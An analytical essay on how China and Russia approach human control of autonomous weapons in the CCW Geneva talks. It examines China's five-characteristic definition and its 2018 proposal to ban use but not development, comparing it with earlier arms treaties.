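# Chinese and Russian positions on human control of autonomous weapons

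## The Geneva talks and the vocabulary of human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014 governments have been arguing over whether such weapons need new international law, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Diplomats there usually call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

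Hardly any government defends weapons outside human control, and China and Russia both say that humans must stay in control. But China says it would accept a treaty banning some autonomous weapons, whereas Russia holds that existing law and its own national procedures are enough. On the day a CCW review conference opened in November 2026, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that Russia and the United States looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules. China's willingness to sign a treaty doesn't mean it would have to give up more weapons than Russia, because that depends on which weapons the treaty's wording covers. Military interest explains some of their disagreement over a treaty, but the words "autonomous" and "control" are also less precise than they seem.

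### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, and their lists vary. Five steps are enough here:

1. Find: notice that something is there.
2. Identify: work out what it is (a tank, say, and not a tractor).
3. Select: settle on this particular tank as the thing to attack.
4. Strike, or in diplomats' language "engage".
5. Assess: look at what the strike did and whether another is necessary.

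A machine can take over any step of the targeting cycle and leave the rest to people. In the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), states acknowledged that autonomy is a spectrum, that it can cover all or part of the targeting cycle, and that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. It is therefore often better to ask which steps are autonomous than whether the weapon is.

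By 2019 states generally agreed to concentrate on two "critical functions", selecting targets and striking them, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). On this view, a drone that flies itself home after a mission raises few objections, while a drone that picks its own targets raises many, even if a pilot steers it.

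States still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. UNODA's *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), an informal note from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, broadly describes them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A common alternative refers to weapons that "identify, select and engage" targets. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe a dispute over whether to include "identify". India, Japan and Singapore want a weapon to count only if it does all three, because they fear that a looser wording would cover guided missiles. Most other states answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the scope too much.

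States also disagree about the word "lethal", which is in the title of the talks. In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. Most states wanted to drop it because death is an effect of how someone uses a weapon, and a definition that requires lethality might exclude weapons that wound people or damage property. Bruun and her co-authors interpret both disputes as disagreements about how many weapons a future agreement would cover, which seems right.

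### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for the human role is the "loop", the cycle of steps above. A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, waits over an area and then dives on a target. An army might, for example, send one over a stretch of road to look for artillery.

With a human *in* the loop, a drone that finds a gun reports it and attacks only if an operator looks at the picture and approves. With a human *on* the loop, the drone reports the gun and attacks unless the operator calls it off. So if the operator does nothing, the drone holds its fire in the first case and attacks in the second. With the human *out* of the loop, the drone attacks without approval and nobody can stop it, perhaps because the army designed it that way or because the enemy has jammed the radio link.

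The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) told the Geneva talks that a supervisor on the loop needs enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. It also warned that such supervision is no panacea. Operators are prone to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output over their own doubts), they may have a poor picture of the situation, and the machine can act as a "moral buffer" between them and the killing. An operator who watches forty drones and has two seconds for each is formally on the loop but has little chance to intervene. Requiring an operator to approve each attack also does little to guarantee human control if the operator approves everything.

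The phrase "human in the loop" also describes only the moment of use. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2022) distinguishes control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and control through human–machine interaction during use. A commander might limit a munition to attacking one type of radar, for twenty minutes, over open sea. If nobody can recall it after launch, the human is out of the loop, even though the commander has constrained the weapon quite tightly.

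The experts' 2018 report describes the human role even more broadly. It lists a sequence of "touch points" between people and a weapon: political direction before development; research; testing and certification; deployment and command; use and abort; and assessment afterwards. This is a sensible way to think about responsibility, but it also means that a government can sincerely say "humans control this weapon" when it is referring to testing and the chain of command, while its listeners assume that a person can abort an attack.

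### The convention and the consensus rule

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. According to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the main treaty contains general procedures, and the prohibitions are in five legally binding protocols covering undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol. The laser protocol of 1995 is an encouraging precedent for campaigners, because states banned the weapon before anyone had used it. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, including China and Russia.

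The talks on autonomy began after Christof Heyns, a United Nations human rights expert, called in 2013 for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robots". CCW parties held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. UNODA counts every CCW party as a member of the group, and other states, international organizations, academics and campaigners may attend.

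The group and the conferences above it decide by consensus, unlike the United Nations General Assembly, which decides by majority. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out that a single objecting nation can therefore block a mandate or a decision in the CCW. Every state can thus veto any future protocol and the wording of each report along the way.

That veto shaped the group's best-known product, the eleven guiding principles. The group agreed on ten in 2018, in a session that both China and Russia attended, and added one more in 2019, after which the CCW parties endorsed the full set. The most important are these:

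- International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones.
- Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- Human–machine interaction, at whatever stage of a weapon's life it occurs, should ensure that use of the weapon complies with the law; how much interaction, and of what kind, depends on the context and the weapon.
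- Armed forces must operate these systems within a responsible chain of human command and control.
- States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon before they adopt it.

The other principles cover hacking, terrorists, proliferation, risk assessment, the possible use of the technology to uphold the law, the need to avoid describing machines as if they were people, the protection of peaceful uses, and the CCW as the right place for the discussion. None is binding, and states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

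Endorsing the eleven principles does not require a government to give up any weapons. The word "control" occurs in them only once, in the phrase about command, where it refers to military hierarchy as much as to the machine. The phrase "human control" had appeared on its own in the group's earlier reports, but Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount that the United States insisted on removing it from the 2019 report. "Human–machine interaction" became the umbrella term. Article 36 (2019), a British advocacy group, pointed out that the paragraph on this interaction was the only addition to the 2018 text.

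Progress afterwards was slow. The group met for 20 days in 2021 and adopted no substantive report. The parties' five-yearly review conference that December did affirm, in UNODA's summary, that states must not use a lethal autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, a rule that already applies to all weapons.

From 2022, discussion moved towards a two-tier approach that would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limit the rest. Bruun and her co-authors see growing support for this structure but no agreement on which weapons belong in which tier. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", where "instrument" may mean a treaty or something with no legal force. The review conference of November 2026 kept that ambiguity after Russia refused the word "negotiate",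 as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners want a firmer standard than the guiding principles contain, which they call "meaningful human control". It would require humans to understand and be able to direct each use of force. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases such as one operator supervising forty drones, too many to direct individually. The Red Cross used the phrase in the full title of its statement to the 2026 conference, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), and urged states to act now to preserve such control.

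It remains a proposal, though the broader idea has wide support. Human Rights Watch (2020), speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, estimated that at least three-quarters of the states in that year's debate had focused on human control. It preferred "control" to the alternatives as the stronger and broader term. The United States has favoured "human judgment", partly because it argues that "control" can be read in contradictory ways. In 2025 the group's chair tried to reconcile the two positions with the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states liked the phrase but still disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that existing law already implies such control. The United States replied that control and judgment are useful ways of complying with the law but that the law does not require them.

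### What the law already demands

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules come up constantly in Geneva. *Distinction* requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This judgment depends on the circumstances and can change within minutes, for instance if a school bus pulls up beside a targeted gun. *Precautions* require those who plan and carry out attacks to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

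The duty to cancel an attack is hardest to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) recorded that the expert group's 2019 agenda included whether autonomy in selecting and striking targets makes rules like this one harder to apply.

All three rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which China and Russia are both parties. Article 36 of the protocol, after which the advocacy group is named, adds the weapon review, in which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

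Each state carries out its own reviews at its own discretion and does not have to share the results. Austria objected in 2019 that this procedure does not build international standards, and the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, added that components using machine learning can be hard to review. The European Union and the Netherlands wanted more openness about reviews, which would help address Austria's objection but would not make those components easier to review.

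Reviews matter so much because the talks take place under the CCW. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017) observes that by choosing this forum, states framed autonomy mainly as a matter of humanitarian law, with less room for human rights and ethics. Within that frame, existing law does not further restrict a weapon that demonstrably meets the legal standards.

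### Three separate questions

A statement that "humans must control autonomous weapons" leaves three things open, and states can mix their answers freely.

China and Russia both define autonomous weapons in ways that exclude most weapons now in service. A government with a narrow enough definition can support a total ban and give up almost none of its arsenal.

Some definitions of human control require a person to approve each strike, others require a working abort button, and others require careful testing followed by a lawful order. The loitering munition over the road might meet only the last of these definitions.

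The state that owns a weapon could judge through its own review whether human control is sufficient, or a treaty could set a standard that other governments can hold that state to. A government might adopt a very demanding idea of control and still insist on being the only judge of whether it has met it. A treaty that required "context-appropriate" control would not settle who decides unless it also said who assesses the context.

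## China's 2018 definition by five characteristics

In April 2018 China gave the expert group its own definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. The document, which UNODA lists under the plain title "Position Paper" (CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7), names five basic characteristics. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reproduce them alongside the definitions of other governments and organizations:

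- Lethality: the weapon has enough payload, and the means, to kill.
- Autonomy: "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
- Indiscriminate effect: the weapon kills and maims whatever the circumstances and whoever or whatever is in front of it.
- Evolution: the device learns by itself from its environment and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations".

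Within days, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted a protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons (Kania 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). What such a ban would cover depends on how the five characteristics are read. On the most natural reading, a weapon must have all five to meet the definition, and it is hard to name one that does.

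### What each characteristic requires

The lethality criterion is easy to satisfy because it requires only a payload that can kill. A missile aimed at an unmanned radar truck meets it, since the warhead would kill anyone nearby. Jammers, unarmed scout drones and weapons that only stun people do not meet it.

The autonomy criterion requires that no human intervene during the "entire process" of a task, which is stricter than the familiar idea of a human out of the loop. A drone that an operator steers for ten minutes and then leaves to find and attack targets on its own would not meet it, because a human intervened in part of the process. The wording also leaves open when a task begins. If it begins when a commander chooses an area and orders a launch, no weapon in service qualifies, since a human always makes those decisions, but if it begins after launch, many ordinary fire-and-forget missiles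 qualify. The Netherlands avoided this problem in its 2017 definition by stating that a human decision to deploy the weapon comes first.

The Dutch definition also addresses termination, as it includes an attack that no human can stop once it is under way. An abort signal or a remote self-destruct command takes a weapon outside China's definition. Kania points out that a failsafe that shuts the weapon down when it malfunctions does too. China's criterion is whether a way to stop the device exists, so a weapon with an abort function presumably stays outside the definition even while the enemy is jamming the signal.

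Of the five characteristics, indiscriminate effect excludes the most weapons from China's definition. It describes a weapon that kills "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", whereas real autonomous weapons select targets, sometimes wrongly, using a target profile, which is a set of measurable signs such as weight, engine noise or radar signal. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) explains that these profiles usually fit some unintended targets as well as the intended ones, because a broader profile misses fewer real targets. A drone that mistakes every fifth tractor for a tank endangers farmers, but it falls outside the definition because it isn't attacking regardless of target.

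The evolution characteristic excludes any weapon whose software stays fixed after it leaves the factory, even if engineers used machine learning to build that software. It also excludes weapons that learn only in ways their makers expected. It is unclear whose expectations count, since an engineer may foresee behaviour that surprises the officer using the weapon. It is also unclear what counts as learning. A comment in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post, raises the question of whether the requirement is too vague for AI agents that keep an external memory or pick up a task from a few examples. Such an agent can change its behaviour substantially while its underlying model stays the same.

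### All five at once

Eurasia Review's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that most governments in the talks accept full autonomy and the capacity to kill as part of the definition, though by 2025 most of them wanted to drop the word "lethal". The other three characteristics make China's definition much narrower. If a weapon either has or lacks each of the five, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. A definition that required only lethality and autonomy would cover eight of them, while China's covers one. Many of the 32 combinations describe nothing anyone would build, so this isn't a count of weapons, but it does show how quickly a definition narrows when a weapon must have every characteristic on a list.

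A manufacturer could also avoid the definition easily, because a weapon that lacks any one of the five characteristics falls outside it. The easiest characteristic to remove is the impossibility of termination. Adding a receiver for an abort code would remove it without making the weapon any less capable of finding and killing people by itself.

China appears to require all five characteristics, although its wording leaves some doubt. The 2018 text introduces them with the words "include but not be limited to", which could mean that the list is a set of examples. But the sentence is about what LAWS should include, so it can also be read as allowing further required characteristics, which would make the category smaller. When China reused the list in its 2022 working paper for the CCW expert group, it condemned weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Strictly speaking, this doesn't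 clear a weapon with only four, but most readers have concluded that it does, and China has had years to correct them if they are wrong. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), treats the five as cumulative and finds the threshold unchanged in China's contributions through the 2025 sessions.

Other governments also defined autonomous weapons narrowly. France wrote in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons "do not currently exist" and would have no link to the military chain of command. Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction". Russia told the expert group that no working definition could include existing highly automated systems, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 3*, a newsletter on the talks.

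China stands apart because it attached such a narrow definition to a call for a ban. Its own armed forces had also been using a broader one. Kania quotes a 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms that defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that fits this entry can distinguish its targets, so it would lack the indiscriminate effect that the diplomats' definition requires. The Chinese military therefore had a name for a class of weapon that the proposed ban would not cover. This does not prove bad faith, since the dictionary entry defines a term and the diplomats were specifying what to ban.

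### Four weapons and the definition

In the table, a task is assumed to begin at launch, or at take-off for a remotely piloted drone. Under this reading, the definition covers the most weapons.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human intervention | Nobody can stop it | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation loitering munition with no recall link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it seeks radars | No | Outside |
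| Drone that picks vehicles by image recognition after losing its link | Yes | No, someone flew it earlier | Only after the link fails | No, it seeks vehicles | No, its software is fixed | Outside |
| Swarm with an abort signal | Yes | Yes, if nobody uses the signal | No | Depends on its targets | Depends on its software | Outside |
| Imagined weapon with no off switch that keeps learning in the field | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not at first, perhaps later | Yes | Outside at launch, possibly inside later |

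Israel's Harpy is the standard example of an anti-radiation munition, a weapon that homes in on the radio waves a radar gives off. Its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, some analysts think it already counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, and China is among the countries that bought it, as Eurasia Review reports. The Harpy falls well outside China's definition because it attacks only one kind of target and doesn't learn. Yet its way of telling targets apart is crude. If the enemy parks a radar beside a hospital, the radio waves carry no information about the hospital. Whether a particular launch is lawful then depends on what the commander knew about the area, which China's definition doesn't address.

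The drone with the broken link is harder to classify under any definition, because its autonomy changes in mid-flight. A human controls it until the jamming starts, and then it finds and attacks vehicles alone. Something like this may have happened in Libya. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had hunted retreating fighters without direct human control, but the manufacturer's chief executive insisted that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. Bode and colleagues think it is difficult to verify which account is right. The dispute doesn't matter for China's definition, because nothing suggests, even on the panel's account, that the munition attacked regardless of target or taught itself new functions.

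The swarm's abort signal puts it outside China's definition whatever its other characteristics, even if operators would have too little time to use the signal or too little information to know when to use it. The example is realistic. Kania notes that on the day in April 2018 when China's delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements appear contradictory only if the diplomats and the air force meant the same thing by "fully autonomous".

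The definition seems to be meant for machines like the imagined learning weapon, but even this weapon falls outside it at first. Suppose an army launches it with a list of permitted targets, and it learns from experience that trucks tend to lead it to tanks, and later that people tend to lead it to trucks. At launch it discriminates between targets, and it acquires all five characteristics only if its learning erases that distinction entirely. A legal review before deployment would have examined the weapon while it was still permitted, and by the time the ban applied, nobody could stop it.

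### Whether a ban would forbid anything new

China's definition includes only indiscriminate weapons. International humanitarian law already forbids the use of weapons that can't be directed at a specific military target, whether or not they learn or have an off switch. The proposed ban would therefore cover a small part of what is already illegal. China can't easily reply that existing law doesn't cover such weapons, since all states seemed to agree in 2017 that humanitarian law was the best framework for judging them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*.

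A ban on a specific type of weapon can be useful even where a general rule already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. Under the general rule, the state that owns a weapon normally judges for itself whether it is indiscriminate. Mako finds that China discloses very little about its weapon reviews, and that other major powers also share little. A treaty that names a type of weapon leaves less to the owner's judgment. In the position paper its delegation submitted to the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in 2016, China supported a binding protocol modelled on the ban on blinding lasers.

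The reply does not work very well for these five characteristics because a foreign inspector would struggle to check them. An expert can examine a laser and work out whether it would blind someone, but an abort function or a capacity for learning depends on software, which the owner can change quickly and has strong reasons to keep secret. Specific bans also add most when they cover more than use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, so other governments can object before anyone uses them. China's 2018 proposal did not cover development, the part of a ban that would have added most to existing law.

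The ban could also do harm by appearing to approve every weapon it doesn't cover. Kania warned that it might implicitly legitimize semi-autonomous weapons, and even fully autonomous ones that lacked some of the listed characteristics. Taddeo and Blanchard similarly argue that any definition built around futuristic machines draws attention away from existing weapons and those likely to appear soon. The worry is overstated as a legal matter, since a weapon outside the definition would still have to comply with humanitarian law, and Mako stresses that many such weapons might not. It is stronger as a political matter, because a government that had signed a treaty against "killer robots" could cite its signature in response to questions about its drones.

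### Whether anyone would build such a weapon

Critics also doubt that a ban based on this definition would cover any real weapon. A machine that an army cannot stop, that kills the army's own soldiers as readily as the enemy's and that develops in unexpected ways is a poor means of winning a war. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots should work together, calls the criteria "technologically and logically implausible" in a footnote. The last two characteristics are hard to reconcile, because learning normally means getting better at something, such as finding the right targets, while the definition describes a machine that learns but still attacks indiscriminately.

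The Chinese military has its own reasons not to want a weapon that fits this definition, so China may have been offering to give up something it had never wanted. Kania describes a centralized command culture in which commanders are reluctant to give much freedom even to human subordinates. The military also answers to the Communist Party, so its weapons must be safe for the Party. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Party.

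But armies have wanted weapons with most of these characteristics. An ordinary anti-personnel landmine arguably has four of the five, lacking only evolution. It is lethal, it works without human intervention once a soldier has laid it, and it kills civilians as well as soldiers. Deminers can dig it up, but the army that laid it cannot switch it off. The claim that no army would use an unstoppable and indiscriminate weapon is therefore false as a generalization, and in a war where jamming cuts every radio link, commanders have a new reason to do without an abort signal. The evolution requirement may be there because, without it, a definition meant for intelligent machines would also cover simple devices like landmines.

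States can also ban a weapon before anybody wants it. The ban on blinding lasers was easier to agree on because no army yet depended on them. But in 1995 states could already build a blinding laser and everybody knew what one was, whereas no one has shown how a single weapon would combine the five characteristics.

### How Chinese delegates see it

Some Chinese diplomats have an answer to the charge that the definition is empty. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023), which draws on interviews with them, examines why China supports a legal ban while promoting such a narrow understanding of what it would ban. The delegates did not regard the definition as narrow, according to a passage quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*. They thought technology was advancing so fast that weapons with no human oversight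 at all could soon be a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

This is a forecast, and part of it has proved fairly accurate. As Mako observes, AI-enabled drones with significant autonomous functions had been used in recent wars by 2026. But "no human oversight" describes only autonomy and, at a stretch, the impossibility of termination. A drone can operate with no oversight and still seek only armoured vehicles, using software that never changes. For the definition to become useful, weapons would also have to become indiscriminate and self-developing, and the delegates give no reason to expect that. Diplomats also have an obvious motive to defend their government's text, so the interviews are better evidence of how China justifies the definition than of why it chose it.

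Qiao-Franco and Bode look for the reasons in what Chinese institutions do as well as in what diplomats say. They examine practices, roughly the regular ways people in a field work, in four areas: the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. Their premise is that such habits shape what people come to regard as appropriate. If engineers keep building systems that give the operator only a few seconds to object, a few seconds may come to seem like a normal amount of human control, even if no government ever announced such a standard.

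Applied to China, the method yields "many shades of grey" rather than a single doctrine of human control. Competing practices in the four areas influence China's position in different ways. On this account, the narrow definition serves partly to separate lethal autonomous weapons from the uses of AI that China considers beneficial. That fits a warning in the 2018 paper, quoted by Kania, against any prejudged outcome "which may impede the development of AI technology". A broad definition might threaten civilian research and industry as well as weapons programmes, particularly because China deliberately blurs the boundary between civilian and military work.

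Kania is more suspicious of China's motives. She connects the definition with the Chinese military's concept of legal warfare, the use of law to restrict or delegitimize an adversary while avoiding restriction oneself. China might then hope that public opinion would put more pressure on democracies than on Beijing. The two explanations are compatible, since a compromise between ministries can also be useful against a rival, and the text of the definition isn't enough to choose between them. Qiao-Franco and Bode's explanation has the advantage of showing why a government might hold its position sincerely and still leave itself so much latitude. The best evidence for Kania's explanation would be internal documents showing that officials chose the wording for its effect on the United States, but she offers none.

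Chinese specialists have also debated these matters among themselves. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps the domestic debate across official, military and academic writing, and identifies strategic ambiguity as one of its principles, used to balance international cooperation against national security. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* describes an article by AI experts at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science who feared a superintelligence that could "evolve itself" and end up controlling society. This fear roughly matches the evolution characteristic in China's definition. The same experts also asked who would be accountable when an AI-guided weapon destroys a civilian target by mistake, but China's definition excludes such a weapon because it was meant to hit something else.

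## China's proposal to ban use but not development

On 13 April 2018, the last day of that spring's expert group session, China proposed a treaty that would ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, leaving armies free to design, build and stockpile them. Kania quotes the Chinese delegation's "desire to negotiate and conclude" a CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems".

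The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked the delegation what it meant. Wareham told the meeting that same day that China had confirmed its call was "limited to use only" (*Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2018). Her fuller account, *Report on Activities* (2018), adds that China did not support banning development or production. The Campaign still counted China among the 26 countries calling for a ban, but marked its name with an asterisk. The evidence that China wanted to ban only use is therefore its own wording and the campaigners' account of its answer. Their account is probably accurate, since they wanted a wider ban and had no reason to invent a narrower one.

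### From the 2016 paper to the 2018 statement

China first called for a new international instrument in December 2016, as Human Rights Watch noted at the time. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), it doubted that autonomous weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians, denied that they could make proportionate decisions, and expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable. It argued that national weapon reviews would not solve these problems because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. China therefore supported a binding protocol "on issues related to the use of LAWS", similar to the one on blinding lasers.

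"Issues related to the use" could mean a ban, or only rules about when and where an army may use the weapons. In the same paper, China dismissed "meaningful human control" as too vague to define the human role. It also wrote that these weapons are well suited to dangerous missions where there is a nuclear, biological or chemical threat. A government that expects such a military advantage has a reason to keep development legal.

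By November 2017 China sounded more urgent. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, lists China among eight states that repeated their support for a binding ban one morning. China urged the others not to "build the fence after the sheep are eaten" and asked for "preventative diplomacy". Acheson does not name China among the six states that called that afternoon for a ban on development, production and use, even though China's remarks sound like an argument for stopping the weapons before anyone has them.

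China's April 2018 position paper, which set out the five characteristics, no longer expressed support for a protocol. In it, China asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". A few days later, the Chinese delegation called for a protocol. Kania interprets this as strategic ambiguity and a preference for keeping options open. The delegation may also simply have received new instructions that week, and the public texts are consistent with either explanation.

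### What a weapons treaty can forbid

A treaty can intervene at any of several stages in the life of a weapon. For a drone swarm, they would look like this:

- *Research*: a laboratory studies how a hundred drones can divide up an area among themselves.
- *Development*: a company turns the results into a particular weapon and tests it.
- *Production*: a factory builds the weapon in quantity.
- *Stockpiling*: an army stores it.
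- *Transfer*: a government sells it or gives it to another state or an armed group.
- *Use*: a commander launches it in a conflict.

Earlier treaties differ in how many of these acts they forbid.

| Agreement | Development | Production and stockpiling | Transfer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol on gas and bacteriological warfare (1925) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
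| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-personnel landmine treaty (1997) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China's proposal of April 2018 | No | No | No, if "use only" is literal | Yes |

None of the four treaties forbids research itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states make small amounts of toxic agents to study protection against them. China has stayed out of the landmine treaty but belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans development and provides for inspections of its members. So China does not object in principle to banning the development of a weapon.

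China made its proposal within the CCW, which partly explains why it covered only use. The convention's full title refers to prohibitions or restrictions "on the use" of certain weapons, and Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen describe its protocols in the same terms in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*. But the laser protocol, which China had cited as a model, also forbids its parties to transfer the weapons to anyone. Taken literally, China's proposal was narrower, because it would have allowed a state that had promised never to use fully autonomous weapons to sell them to a state that had made no such promise.

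### Why the laser protocol allows production

Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the laser negotiations, recounts them in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). The draft sent to the 1995 conference had the words "produce and" in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Ten states wanted to ban production. Four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman also thought a production ban would need intrusive inspections. The ban on transfer survived because Austria insisted on it, warning that a party might pass the weapon to a state outside the protocol that would then use it.

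The negotiators left production out because they could not settle verification in time. Few of them seem to have thought that producing blinding lasers was acceptable. In their final declaration, the parties recognized a need for the "total prohibition" of these weapons and left open the possibility that a later conference would discuss production again.

China had a commercial interest in the outcome. In the spring of 1995, the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. China had expressed no view on a laser ban before the conference, but agreed to negotiate once there. It rejected a German draft against *ordering* soldiers to blind people as too weak, because a soldier might do so on his own initiative.

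Doswald-Beck later reported signs that Norinco had withdrawn the device. The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in the same month that the conference adopted the protocol. Both programmes seem to have ended even though production remained legal, which is good evidence for China's approach. An army has little reason to buy a weapon that it is not allowed to use. But Norinco was looking for foreign customers, so the ban on transfer may have mattered more to it than the ban on use.

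The blinding-laser precedent may not carry over to autonomous weapons. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) combines two historical studies into a list of twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Only one, strong public campaigning, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers because they had substitutes, such as lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and they knew exactly what they were giving up. Autonomous weapons can do things that no other weapon can, and there is no agreement on which weapons count as autonomous.

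Crootof was writing about a ban on autonomous weapons in general. A ban using China's definition would meet more of the twelve conditions, because the weapons it describes are indiscriminate, no army relies on them, and they would probably not work very well. States could agree to such a ban more easily for these reasons, but it would also achieve less because of them.

### The case for stopping at use

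Research on autonomy is "dual-use", meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. The software that keeps warehouse robots from colliding can also keep drones in formation. In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China warned that general prohibitions or restrictions might undermine states' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

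Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, answers this objection by proposing a narrow ban on research and development. The ban would cover only technology that could be used solely for fully autonomous weapons or that its developers explicitly intended for them. Companies could still develop self-driving cars, but a defence ministry could not contract for a fully autonomous weapon. Algeria made a similar point in the 2017 talks, observing that the laser protocol had not harmed the civilian laser industry.

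The rule would protect civilian research, but that would also make it easy to evade. A ministry could order a swarm with an abort signal and have its own engineers remove the signal later. The boundary is also unclear on the military side. Kania's later Brookings paper, *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), describes the line between a precise "smart weapon" and a partly or fully autonomous one as complex and contested.

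The dual-use argument is rather weak for a weapon with all five characteristics in China's definition. Civilian industry has no use for a machine that kills regardless of target and that nobody can switch off, so a ban on developing one would do it almost no harm. China could reply that its definition includes learning "in a way exceeding human expectations", and that a treaty can't easily forbid engineers to design behavior they don't anticipate. But a treaty could still forbid them to build a lethal learning machine without an off switch.

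The objection that prevailed in 1995 was the difficulty of verification. Crootof doubts that states could tell when another state had violated a ban on autonomous weapons, and this difficulty also affects a ban on use. A doctor can identify a laser injury from a soldier's retina, but a crater does not show whether an operator approved the strike. Limiting the laser protocol to use and transfer made violations easier to detect, but the same limit would help much less with autonomous weapons.

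A third argument is deterrence, since a state may want the same weapon so that it can retaliate if a rival breaks the treaty. Many governments that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 reserved the right to reply with gas if an enemy used it first, and so they kept stockpiles. The main European armies did not use gas against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War, and fear of retaliation was probably one reason. But Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined the protocol.

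Retaliation in kind also makes less sense for autonomous weapons. A country attacked by unsupervised drones can respond with supervised drones or artillery. It needs unsupervised drones only if they are so much faster or harder to jam that no other weapon can match them. Some autonomous weapons might have that advantage, but one that fires indiscriminately seems unlikely to.
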